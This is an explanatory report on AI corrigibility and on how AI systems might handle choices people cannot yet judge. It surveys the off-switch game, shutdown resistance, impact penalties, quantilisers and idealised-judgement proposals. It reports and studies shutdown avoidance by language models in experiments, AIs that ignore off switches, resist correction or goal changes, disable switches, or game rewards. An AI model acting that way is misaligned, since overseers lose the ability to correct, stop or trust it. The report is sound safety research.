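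Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of whether it agrees with them, and checks how many it would have followed if each had been the first it received. If it would have refused many of them, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved the performance of robots whose models were missing features and didn't harm that of robots with correct models. A single irreversible decision allows no such trial period, though an AI could learn something from smaller decisions. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

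*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that programming errors could make even this kind of learner dangerous. In one example, a safe action is worth 1, while a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. The AI has a one in ten chance of containing a sign error that makes the −50 look like +54. In 5 per cent of cases it therefore takes the risky action and loses 50 whatever the person tells it, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. No outcome is worth more than 2, so no orders the person gives can make using the AI worthwhile.

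Adding an off switch that the AI may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty AI calculates a value of 0 for stopping and 54 for continuing, so it continues. If its code forces it to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and switch the AI off if it takes the risky one, which gains her 0.9 on average. The trial period doesn't catch every error either. Carey describes a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. It watches the person choose the good action every time, concludes that it understands her perfectly, and then does the bad one.

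The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown order is a feature, as Milli and colleagues hold, or a bug, as Carey does. It could be either, depending on whether the AI's model is correct. But the person giving the order may be unable to tell whether the model is correct, because the AI would tell her she was making a mistake in either case.

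An AI that defers only because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that believes people know more than it does about what its goal should be. This gives it a reason to let them switch it off, but it may expect better results from avoiding shutdown, studying people until it has nothing more to learn, and then acting on its conclusions. People lose little if its way of learning leads to the right values, but if it leads to the wrong ones, the AI will resist the correction people most need to make. It may even resist before it has finished learning, because it expects to learn more later.

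### Corrigibility as a commitment

In all these cases, the AI decides whether to accept correction using its own estimates, which may themselves need correcting. Corrigibility is meant to avoid this problem. A corrigible AI accepts correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it, even when its own calculation favours continuing. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out four requirements. The AI must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, should repair or report broken safety measures, and must preserve people's ability to correct it and any new systems it creates.

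"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) argues that uncertainty about its goal isn't enough to make an AI accept correction. For example, programmers might tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The AI would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

It is hard to set the right reward for shutting down. An AI that expects less reward for shutting down than for continuing has an incentive to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, while one that expects more has an incentive to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm them. Matching the two rewards could remove both incentives, but a small extra reward can restore one. In one of Carey's examples, the AI expects the same reward whether or not it shuts down,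 apart from a trivial bonus for avoiding the button, so it avoids the button. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The AI would also need a reason to keep the module.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving an AI separate goals in a strict order of priority. The goals, from highest to lowest, are to wait for the person's decision, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid actions that close off future options, and do its task well. No expected benefit from the task can outweigh deference, so an AI that was 99 per cent sure of a good result would still wait for the person's decision. Nayebi proves that this works in an extended version of the off-switch game, and that small errors in learning the goals cause only a small risk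 of failure. Developers would still have to train an AI that learned the goals accurately.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that AI systems will resist shutdown in the cases that matter most. A person's urgent request to stop is evidence that something terrible may happen, so an AI that cares about people should usually want to comply. This argument is persuasive if the AI trusts the person's judgement, or if the possible harm is so great that even a small increase in its probability is reason enough to stop. It is less persuasive if the AI thinks the person is often wrong. In the earlier example, the person's refusal lowered the AI's confidence only from 80 to 73 per cent.

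Experiments give some support to both sides. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When a prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad notes that continuing would have harmed nobody, so the study is limited evidence about catastrophes. But it suggests that developers can't assume that simply telling a model to accept shutdown will always work.

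Thorstad also warns that a guarantee of shutdown can make an AI less useful. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, which removes one reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad considers a small game in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend its run from two moves to five. An agent with no such preference extends its run only half the time, however many extra coins it could collect. Whether this loss of usefulness is acceptable depends on how likely AI systems are to resist shutdown and how much harm they could do.

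### Passing on human mistakes

The main objection to corrigibility is that a corrigible AI will act on the errors of whoever is in charge. Nayebi's AI would defer to the person who permits bad actions 70 per cent of the time, even though letting her decide is worth −0.2 and stopping is worth 0. It would do so because its highest-ranked goal counts switching itself off as just as bad as acting without permission. Nayebi proves that corrigibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI to do more good than harm.

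To show that his design is beneficial, Nayebi has to assume that the person stops the AI whenever stopping is better on average, given what she knows and what the AI has told her. He also assumes that shutdown is harmless on average. The first assumption may fail for people who struggle to compare complicated plans. The second could fail in the emulation programme, because shutting down an AI that keeps the hardware running might end the lives of everyone on it.

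People can also misuse a corrigible AI on purpose. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to train corrigible systems, acknowledges that someone could change an AI's goal from benefiting society to serving private interests. It therefore calls for care over who may change the goal and how. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) also calls for careful governance to prevent misuse.

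An AI that accepts correction can still warn the person that it expects harm. If an honest warning reduced the share of bad actions she permits from 70 to 60 per cent, deferring to her would be worth 0.6 instead of −0.2. Under Soares and colleagues' definition, an AI might even refuse to carry out a plan and still be corrigible, provided it doesn't deceive people or resist when they respond by altering it or switching it off.

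Suppose the action goes ahead only if both the AI and the person approve it. The table gives the value of each arrangement, assuming that the AI misjudges good and bad actions equally often and that its errors are independent of the person's.

| Who must approve the action | AI errs 20% of the time | AI errs 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| The AI alone | 3.2 | −1.0 |
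| Both | 3.2 | −0.1 |

In this example, requiring her approval makes the average outcome no worse if the AI is as good a judge as it thinks, and prevents most of the loss if its judgement is no better than a coin toss. The benefit would be smaller if she and the AI tended to make the same mistakes, as they might if she knew about the plan only from the AI's briefing.

If a corrigible AI carries out a bad order, people can still change their minds and stop it, whereas an AI that overrides people may also override their attempts to repair the damage. This is a strong reason to prefer corrigibility for most decisions, but a much weaker one when the decision is irreversible. If people regret scanning the first million brains, a corrigible AI will stop when told to, but it can't bring the originals back. The person therefore has to veto such a plan before it begins, when she and the AI may both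 know too little to judge it. An AI that recognises this has a reason to look for a way to wait.

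## Could an AI avoid or postpone the choices people cannot judge?

If people can't tell whether a future would be good, an AI could avoid that future or postpone the choice until they can tell. Either way, people don't have to make a judgement they can't make well, but they can lose something valuable.

### Steering away from ambiguous futures

Armstrong suggests that an AI should treat ambiguity as a reason to avoid an outcome. For example, an AI could try to work out what human preferences imply about a possible world of very lossy copies of people. Armstrong thinks it might do better to avoid that world because human flourishing may have been lost there entirely.

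The rule allows distant futures in which today's morality still applies, even ones with emulated minds. Armstrong would be warier of a world with voluntary human slaves, even though such a world might need no new technology.

In the brain-emulation case, the AI would advise against imperfect copying but could work on scanning that preserves memories or leaves the original brain alive. It could also improve ordinary medicine, which would save some of the same people without raising the question of whether a person survives being copied. But if imperfect copying would have been wonderful, people would miss it and never find out.

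### What waiting is worth

Postponement is less drastic because it keeps the choice open. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose that an irreversible project is equally likely to be worth +100 or −80. Starting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10. Waiting cuts the possible gain to 80, but people then receive a verdict that is right with probability r, whether the project is good or bad. If they go ahead only when the verdict is favourable, waiting is worth

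0.5 × r × 80 − 0.5 × (1 − r) × 80 = 80r − 40.

| Chance that the later verdict is right | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 62.5% | 10 |
| 75% | 20 |
| 90% | 32 |
| 100% | 40 |

Waiting is better than starting now only if r is above 0.625. If people will judge no better than a coin toss after twenty years, they lose by waiting.

The later verdict has to be better still if people already have some ability to judge. If today's verdict is right 70 per cent of the time, following it at once is worth 35 − 12 = 23. Waiting is better only if the later verdict is right more than about 79 per cent of the time. A longer delay may also reduce the gain. If the gain fell to 40, the later verdict would have to be right more than 83 per cent of the time to beat starting without any verdict. If the gain fell to 20, even a perfect verdict would give no advantage.

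Delay would improve people's judgement only if they used it for research, argument, small trials or a long period of collective reflection. In the emulation case, they might scan a few volunteers who were about to die anyway, which would limit the loss if the copies turned out badly. But the copies' reports would be hard to interpret. Persuasive AI systems could also make people's judgement worse during the delay.

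### Knowing when to ask

An AI can wait at the right moment only if it recognises when its past guidance doesn't settle a case. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with an old story about an army program that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the program had learned to recognise brightness. A better system would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask for guidance.

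One way to build such a system is to have it keep every rule that fits its data and ask a person when the rules disagree. An AI unsure whether people care about total or average welfare would then stop and ask before creating ten trillion barely tolerable lives. The difficulty is including the right rules among those it considers. Taylor and colleagues add that neural networks tend to be overconfident, and that many methods for choosing questions assume future cases will resemble past ones. In a morally underdefined situation, the person asked may also have no answer.

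In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how often an agent must ask for help when some mistakes are irreparable. Most learning theory allows mistakes as long as they become rare on average. That isn't enough when one mistake can be catastrophic, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances at every step. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at each of 5,000 steps has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through them all.

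"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking its mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. The agent can do better if the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn and guidance carries over between similar situations. Over a long enough series of decisions, it then avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking about a shrinking share of cases.

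A single unprecedented decision is not part of a long series and has no similar cases to draw on. Two scanning methods might look alike in every technical respect except that only one preserves a person's memories. The guarantee is also limited by how good the mentor is. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same standard, so an agent that meets it may still cause a catastrophe that its mentor would have caused.

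### Penalties for large effects

Another form of caution doesn't require the AI to know which changes are bad. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. The agent's adjusted reward for taking action a in situation s is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

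R is the ordinary reward, and Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve the i-th extra goal after an action. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a factory robot has three extra goals, with attainable values of 10, 6 and 4 if it does nothing. A shortcut that breaks a machine changes them to 4, 7 and 1. The changes add up to 10, half of the original total of 20, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is about 0.33. If the shortcut earns 1, its reward after the penalty is about 0.67. If a slower route earns 0.9 but changes the values by only 1 in total, its adjusted reward is about 0.87, so the robot takes the slower route.

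Increases in the agent's ability to achieve goals count as well as decreases, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost anything. The comparison with doing nothing also restarts at each step. Otherwise, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt might collect its reward and then put the vase back, so that the world ended up as if it had done nothing.

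In five small grid worlds, an agent that planned several steps ahead with this penalty did its task without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or causing the other side effects, and it left its off switch alone. But a version that compared only the immediate effects of its actions disabled the switch, and an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal. In the crate test, five randomly chosen extra goals were enough to prevent side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a larger game in which side effects spread unpredictably over time. In their review *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans called the early results promising but found important problems unsolved.

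In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the idea to language models. They replaced the extra goals with scores from several weaker AI overseers, and let the penalty grow after a harmful action and shrink after a harmless one. In a text adventure game, this cut a model's ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent without lowering its average reward (54.0 before, 55.5 after). A stricter setting cut them to 6.2 per cent, but the reward fell to 39.5.

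The method needs a harmless default action, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Its penalty adjusts after harm has happened, which would be too late for an irreversible decision.

All these penalties measure the size of a change, which is a poor guide to whether people can judge it. A cure for most cancers would transform what people can do, yet few would find it morally ambiguous. Creating a few suffering minds in a computer might hardly change what an AI could achieve. A penalty strong enough to stop the emulation programme could therefore block many changes people would clearly want, and still permit some they can't judge.

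### Settling for a good option

Quantilisers, which pick at random from the better-rated options, limit the damage from overrated plans. Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose post *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market. If nobody has told it to avoid a crash, the most profitable strategy might cause one.

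A quantiliser starts from a source of options that people trust, such as the plans human experts would propose. If it picks at random from the best-rated 1 per cent, it can make any given plan at most 100 times as likely as it was in the original source. So if one expert plan in a million would cause a disaster, the chance of picking such a plan is at most 1 in 10,000, however wrong the ratings are. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, where you can be fairly safe without checking any particular apple.

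The protection weakens with repetition. If every decision carries the full 1 in 10,000 risk, 5,000 decisions carry about a 39 per cent risk of at least one disaster. Someone must also estimate how bad the errors are and decide how much risk to accept, and *Embedded Agency* leaves both questions open. For unprecedented decisions, the larger problem is whether the source can be trusted. Experts have never run an emulation programme, so nobody can say that only one in a million of their plans would be disastrous. If half of their plans would be disastrous, choosing among them at random offers little protection.

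### Planning for the worst

A pessimistic agent deals with uncertainty by assuming that one of the worse possibilities is true. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its possible models of the world by how likely they are. It keeps the most likely models until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 95 per cent, then chooses the plan that does best when each plan is judged by the model in which it does worst.

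Suppose an agent assigns probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent to three models, in which a project is worth +100, +20 and −80 respectively. The project's expected value is +58. If the agent considers only the most probable models needed to reach a combined probability of 85 per cent, it includes the first two, finds a worst case of +20 and goes ahead. If the threshold is 95 per cent, it must include the third model, finds a worst case of −80 and prefers an option worth 0 in every model.

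Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can hand the choice to a mentor when it thinks the mentor might do much better than the agent would in its own worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does about as well as the mentor or better, and hands over choices less and less often. If it is pessimistic enough, it is also very unlikely ever to cause a kind of event that has never happened before, even one its designers never thought to forbid. It would therefore probably never start the emulation programme itself, but the mentor still could. The proof assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers, and the calculations are too demanding to carry out in general.

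*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI trying to be cautious by staying close to what trusted people do gets little protection in new situations. RLHF takes this approach when it penalises a model for straying from the original model. A careful imitator can't rule out strange behaviour in a new situation, because it has never seen what the person it imitates would do there. An agent seeking reward can exploit that uncertainty. More training data helps only very slowly, since simple events without precedent keep occurring.

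Their proof concerns an idealised learner, but they also trained a language model to play a teacher. They rewarded it for positive replies from a student and tested two limits on how far it could depart from its original behaviour. The model learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and still earned half the maximum reward. A second AI compared its conversations with the original model's and preferred the original's about 85 per cent of the time under the tighter limit and 89 per cent under the looser one.

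Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Suppose three equally credible models of a trusted person put the chance that she would start the emulation programme at 50, 30 and 0 per cent. An ordinary imitator would average these to about 27 per cent. The pessimistic imitator they propose uses the lowest figure, 0, so it asks for help instead of starting the programme. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this method well enough to test it.

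Pessimism about ratings is easier to try. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared an ordinary reward model with one trained to be pessimistic. Without a penalty for straying from the language model's original behaviour, the ordinary reward model led to reward hacking and poor performance. With the pessimistic reward model, the language model did better without the penalty than with it. This is encouraging evidence that pessimism helps against overrated answers, but the researchers needed some way to measure how good the answers were, and nobody has such a measure for a plan that runs until 2070.

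### When doing nothing is also a choice

Most of these methods treat inaction, or a trusted person's usual behaviour, as safe. Dai gives a case in which inaction may not be. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient beings. Shutting it down might kill them. But if shutting it down was right, the seemingly safe choice of leaving it running could use up a great deal of computing power that might have created more value elsewhere. The beings might also be suffering.

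Pausing the game and saving its state would be a better way to wait, because the player could resume it later. This still isn't neutral, since the beings would not be living during the pause and might never resume their lives. The emulation case allows no such pause, because people who would have been copied will die during the delay. Attainable utility preservation adds no penalty for those deaths, since it compares each action with doing nothing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues for caution about side effects on the grounds that the world is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. That assumption is sensible for a cleaning robot in a tidy house, but it is weak when someone will die if nothing changes.

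An AI can't always follow a rule to avoid unfamiliar futures, because sometimes every option leads to one. For example, its decision might determine which of two new AI systems people deploy, when either would change the world in unprecedented ways. The AI could still prefer the system that leaves people more able to change course.

The objection is therefore a reason for an AI to compare what would be lost by waiting with what would be lost by acting, as the option-value calculation does, rather than a reason to abandon caution. But that comparison requires the judgement people were trying to postpone, because someone has to decide how bad it is for people to die while others deliberate.

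### Paralysis and rivals

A very cautious AI may do nothing useful. Designers could accept this, let the AI stop whenever no option seems acceptable, and keep it away from jobs where stopping is dangerous, such as running a power grid. The AI could then ask people whether a blocked plan is acceptable after all. But it might word the question to encourage a yes, so designers would need to keep the wording out of its control, for example by having people inspect a standard record of the plan.

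Rivals are harder to deal with, because one developer's caution doesn't bind the others. In the earlier example, if the later verdict will be right 90 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 32. Now suppose that with probability p a careless rival starts the project first, and that the rival's version is worth −20 on average. Waiting is then worth

32(1 − p) − 20p = 32 − 52p.

If starting now is still worth 10 and would stop the rival, waiting is better only if p is below about 0.42. Two developers who each think the other will probably go ahead may therefore both start, though both would rather wait. An enforceable agreement could lower p. An AI could also try to stop the rival by force or sabotage, but that would be the kind of drastic and possibly irreversible act it was meant to avoid.

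### Who decides what is ambiguous?

People don't agree on which situations are ambiguous. Someone who believes that destroying a living brain is always murder and someone who thinks that a person is simply a pattern of information will both consider the emulation programme a clear case. An AI that avoids the programme because the public is divided overrules both, while an AI that ignores the division has to choose between them.

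If people's verdicts on a future keep shifting with the wording of the question or the briefing, the AI has good reason to treat that future as ambiguous. This test is only partial, but it doesn't depend on a theory of personal identity, and it would be harder for the AI to distort than its own opinion of what is unclear, provided it doesn't write the briefings.

Someone must still decide how much instability to allow. A strict limit would make the AI avoid many ordinary reforms, while a loose one would allow choices that people hardly understand. The limit also affects people unequally, since a dying person can't wait twenty years for better scanning as a healthy person can.

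## Could an improved version of human judgement be the reference instead?

If people can't yet judge a choice well, an AI could try to work out what they would think under better conditions and use this idealised judgement as its reference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed a way of doing this in 2004, and Christiano and Armstrong later proposed others. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill suggest instead that people should improve their own judgement through a long period of reflection before taking any irreversible step.

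| Proposal | What improves | Whose judgement counts | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Knowledge, thinking and character | Everyone alive | An AI's prediction of what improved people would agree on |
| Humans consulting HCH | Time and help from copies | One chosen person | The reply of the copy at the top |
| Preference synthesis | Consistency and factual beliefs | One person, later combined with others | A utility function that an AI computes |
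| Long reflection | Time, safety and debate | Real people, ideally everyone | What they decide at the end |

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Fred's volition is for box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known. Yudkowsky wants an AI to extend this idea to all of humanity:

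1. It models the mind of every living person.
2. It predicts what each would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wish to be, and had developed further alongside everyone else.
3. It looks for wishes that these improved people strongly share.
4. It asks what procedure they would want in place of this one, and may replace itself.

Everyone is included because programmers have no right to a larger vote than other people, and because choosing a narrower group would give people a reason to fight over the first version.

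Yudkowsky names three ways the predictions can be weak: spread (unpredictability), muddle (self-contradiction) and distance (how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today). He suggests that a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled wish held by 60 per cent, and that preventing something should require less agreement than making it happen. For example, if our distant future selves will probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a reason to stop anyone from destroying it all, but not to fill people's lives with it now. He later worries that such rules could make early mistakes too hard to undo, and treats the rules as optional.

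If improved people would disagree about the brain-emulation programme, the AI should leave the choice open. If their wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should call a programmer or shut down safely.

### A person consulting copies of himself

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes an idealised form of human judgement called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A man called Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers any question he asks it exactly as he would if he had the same machine. In effect, he consults copies of himself, who consult further copies. Christiano doubted that any real system could match this ideal, but it was the most precise definition of enlightened human judgement he knew.

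HCH adds a great deal of thinking. If each Hugh asks ten questions and the chain goes six levels down, 1,111,111 Hughs work on the problem. But they are all copies of Hugh, so if he has never understood grief, none of them will point that out.

One reader objected that many different machines could fit the definition, some of them weird. If a certain reply is so persuasive that Hugh repeats it whenever he reads it, a machine that always gives that reply predicts him perfectly. Designers could avoid this by starting with Hugh alone, giving the next Hugh a machine that imitates the first, and continuing to add levels. The persuasive reply would then appear only if some copy of Hugh thought of it. But the answers might never settle. If Hugh always contradicted his machine, he would say yes at one level and no at the next.

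### Building one set of values from many

Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences, which are judgements in a person's mental model that one situation is better than another. For example, she might think it better to go to the cinema with a friend than alone. He wants an AI to find these judgements, remove those that rest on factual mistakes, extend the rest to unfamiliar cases, and combine them into a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. The person's views about her own preferences can change how the AI combines them.

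The AI has to put preferences on a common scale before adding them together. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Armstrong said he gave the best outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0. Preferences can also have different weights. For example, a woman's preference for a long life might have a weight of 0.6, and her preference for keeping her memories a weight of 0.4.

| | Copy now | Wait for better scanning | Never copy |
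|---|---|---|---|
| Long life, original score | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Memories, original score | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Long life, rescaled | 1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Memories, rescaled | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weighted total | 0 | 0.08 | −0.08 |

Waiting has the highest total. But if the AI gives the worst outcome 0 and the best 1, the totals become 0.6, 0.52 and 0.4, and copying has the highest total, even though her preferences and their weights haven't changed. Armstrong says he found no scaling method with all the mathematical properties one would want.

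Armstrong replies that the result needs only to be adequate. An AI that gives equal weight to people's pleasure and their other preferences would create a very different future from an AI that splits the weight 45 to 55, but he thinks both futures would be fine. A critic answered that if one set of weights is correct and a small change halves the value achieved by that standard, the loss is as bad as a 50 per cent risk of extinction. Armstrong doesn't think people have a single correct set of weights. His reply works for mixtures that keep some of everything people care about. It is less convincing for the emulation programme, where one scaling method would destroy people's brains now and the other would not.

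*Combining individual preference utility functions*, a post in the same project, considers adding up the results across a population, with each person's preferences weighted by intensity. This is difficult because many preferences concern how other people live. Armstrong would give less weight to a wish to see others suffer, but he finds it hard to decide which preferences count as such a wish, since even enjoying a win at chess involves someone else losing.

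*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the ideas that human values are built from preferences and that rationality consists of maximising a utility function. It proposes that AI systems follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected would agree on. This makes sense for an assistant or a tutor, but people have not yet agreed on standards for an AI that advises on copying minds.

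### The long reflection

In 2020, Ord described the long reflection as the second stage of a three-stage plan. People would first make humanity safe from catastrophes that could end it, then think about what kind of future to aim for, and only then pursue it. They wouldn't have to settle every moral question, but they would need enough confidence before each irreversible step.

This proposal doesn't require an AI to calculate what improved people would say. People could also try things on a small scale and learn from living with them. Ord estimates that a year's delay puts only about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies beyond humanity's reach, so 10,000 years of thought would put about one part in 500,000 out of reach. But about 60 million people die each year, or six billion over a century at that rate.

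It is also unclear who could enforce the delay. MacAskill describes a paradox in which people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from making one set of values permanent. Hanson objected that a world government strong enough to prevent irreversible change might never let the reflection end.

### Can a sheltered person judge what she hasn't lived?

To protect the reference from manipulation, Dai proposed that an AI's ultimate goal refer to the conclusions of idealised people, such as emulated people living together in a safe and familiar virtual environment. The AI would learn from real people at first because it couldn't compute the ideal. If real people's values later became corrupted, it could ignore them, and it should resist their attempts to change its ultimate goal. The proposal is therefore dangerous if the AI has the ideal wrong, because people could no longer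 correct it.

Shah's first response was that he would often trust real people in a situation more than idealised people reasoning about it from a distance. He gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who knew that waterboarding was very unpleasant but thought it was an acceptable way to interrogate people until he underwent it himself.

Christiano replied that if an experience would improve someone's views, her idealised version can choose to have it. Dai added that the idealised person could wait until she had found a safe way to have it, whereas real people may have to face strange situations before they are ready. Shah withdrew his objection. However, an idealised person might spare herself waterboarding even if her real counterpart needed to know what it was like. She might also behave differently if she worked out that she was in a simulation.

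The reply also works only if she can return from the experience and compare it with what she knew before. Someone who tries living as an imperfect copy may lose the memories she needs for the comparison. Running her in a safe virtual world is already a form of emulation, so the AI would have to answer part of the disputed question before asking her.

Philosophers had met a similar problem in ideal-adviser theories, which say that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want for her. In 1994 David Sobel objected that some lives can't be understood without living them, and that living one can prevent a person from learning what another is like. For example, someone who has been very rich can't learn what it is like to be content without ever having known luxury. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end,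 but it is unclear why anyone should trust her judgement after the shock of recovering them. She might also see an ordinary life as we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead.

One reply is to use many advisers, each of whom has lived one life, and let them bargain or vote. This avoids having to combine incompatible experiences in one mind. But someone has to decide how many votes each life gets, and a thousand copies of a contented adviser could outvote one adviser who remembers what they lost.

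### Which idealisation?

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that many idealisations are possible and that choosing one is itself a value judgement. He uses the example of a novel that turns nearly everyone who reads it into an egoist, although it contains no false statements or faulty logic. An altruist has to decide whether her idealised self should read it. If her idealised self reads the novel, she will say it opened her eyes, but if she doesn't, she may call it brainwashing.

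Requiring full information may not be a neutral way to improve someone's judgement. Carlsmith points out that a fully informed being might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and might prefer patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines to a world of happy puppies, for reasons no human could follow. If a person uses her present values to choose a procedure for idealising her judgement, she relies on the values it was meant to improve. Letting her idealised self choose is circular, because she must first decide which idealised self to ask. Carlsmith concludes that people can consult such hypothetical selves but must decide for themselves how much authority to give them.

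In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks attitudes create values should idealise those attitudes at all. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery couldn't make the reading wrong. Similarly, if attitudes create values, they can't be wrong about those values, so the need to correct errors can't be the reason to idealise them.

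There is a good reason to correct a person's factual mistakes, which is that doing so serves what they already care about. A man who wants to make his puppy happy would not want this if he knew the puppy was an unconscious robot. Improving his character is harder to justify in this way. An AI could therefore correct for factual mistakes with some confidence, but it would need much more care before acting on what a kinder or braver version of someone would want.

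Yudkowsky responds to the problem of choice by arguing that the first procedure only has to be good enough to find a better one. He accepts that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, as long as each leads to a good world. Armstrong is more worried about drift. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate and keeps creating still more compassionate successors. Each successor approves of the next, but they come to value insects as much as people, then rocks too, and finally remove humanity to protect the mountains. His remedy is to check every stage against what compassion meant to the original person. That limits drift but could block real moral progress, because many people in 1800 would have rejected much that is widely accepted today.

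### Learning from what people do

Before an AI can improve anyone's judgement, it needs evidence of what that person values now. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues against training AI to match observed human behaviour, as RLHF does. One reason is that the people who provide the data may not be typical. Suppose 60 per cent of the public opposes the emulation programme, but half the opponents refuse to use the AI that collects opinions, while all the supporters use it. Only 43 per cent of users will be opposed, and collecting opinions from a million more users won't correct the figure. Using AI can also change people's preferences, so later data partly reflects the AI's influence.

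Rodemann and colleagues would rather train AI on explicit principles, because people often endorse good principles and then fail to follow them. They also accept learning from people who inspect a trained model and correct it. Their case study compared two ways of choosing each next word with GPT-2 XL, an old language model. One method scored higher on resemblance to human writing (87.2 to 82.8). The other scored higher on a measure based on fixed rules about coherence and variety (89.7 to 82.2), and 66 per cent of human evaluators also found its text more coherent. The result shows that imitating people can differ from giving them what they prefer. But the case study relies on observed human judgement to decide which measure was right, so it hardly supports doing without such judgement.

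Principles may also leave the answer open. One that Rodemann and colleagues favour is transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. They describe a method that asks about some pairs and infers the rest. The woman described earlier in this report ranks the emulation programme above waiting, waiting above a ban, and a ban above the programme. The method would give her a consistent ranking by leaving out the question whose answer would contradict it. If the AI asks only about the first two pairs, it infers that the programme is best. If it asks only about the last two, it infers that waiting is best.

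### The order of arguments

The experiments on philosophers suggest that reflection could depend on order in the same way. Suppose a person has accepted one argument for the emulation programme and one against. Each time she accepts a new argument, the chance that it favours the programme equals the share of her accepted arguments that already do. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn.

Her view always settles. After 1,000 arguments, one more can move the share in favour by only about 0.1 percentage points. But that share is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, and whichever side wins the first new argument has a 75 per cent chance of ending up with the majority. A stable conclusion is therefore poor evidence that she would have reached the same conclusion by another route.

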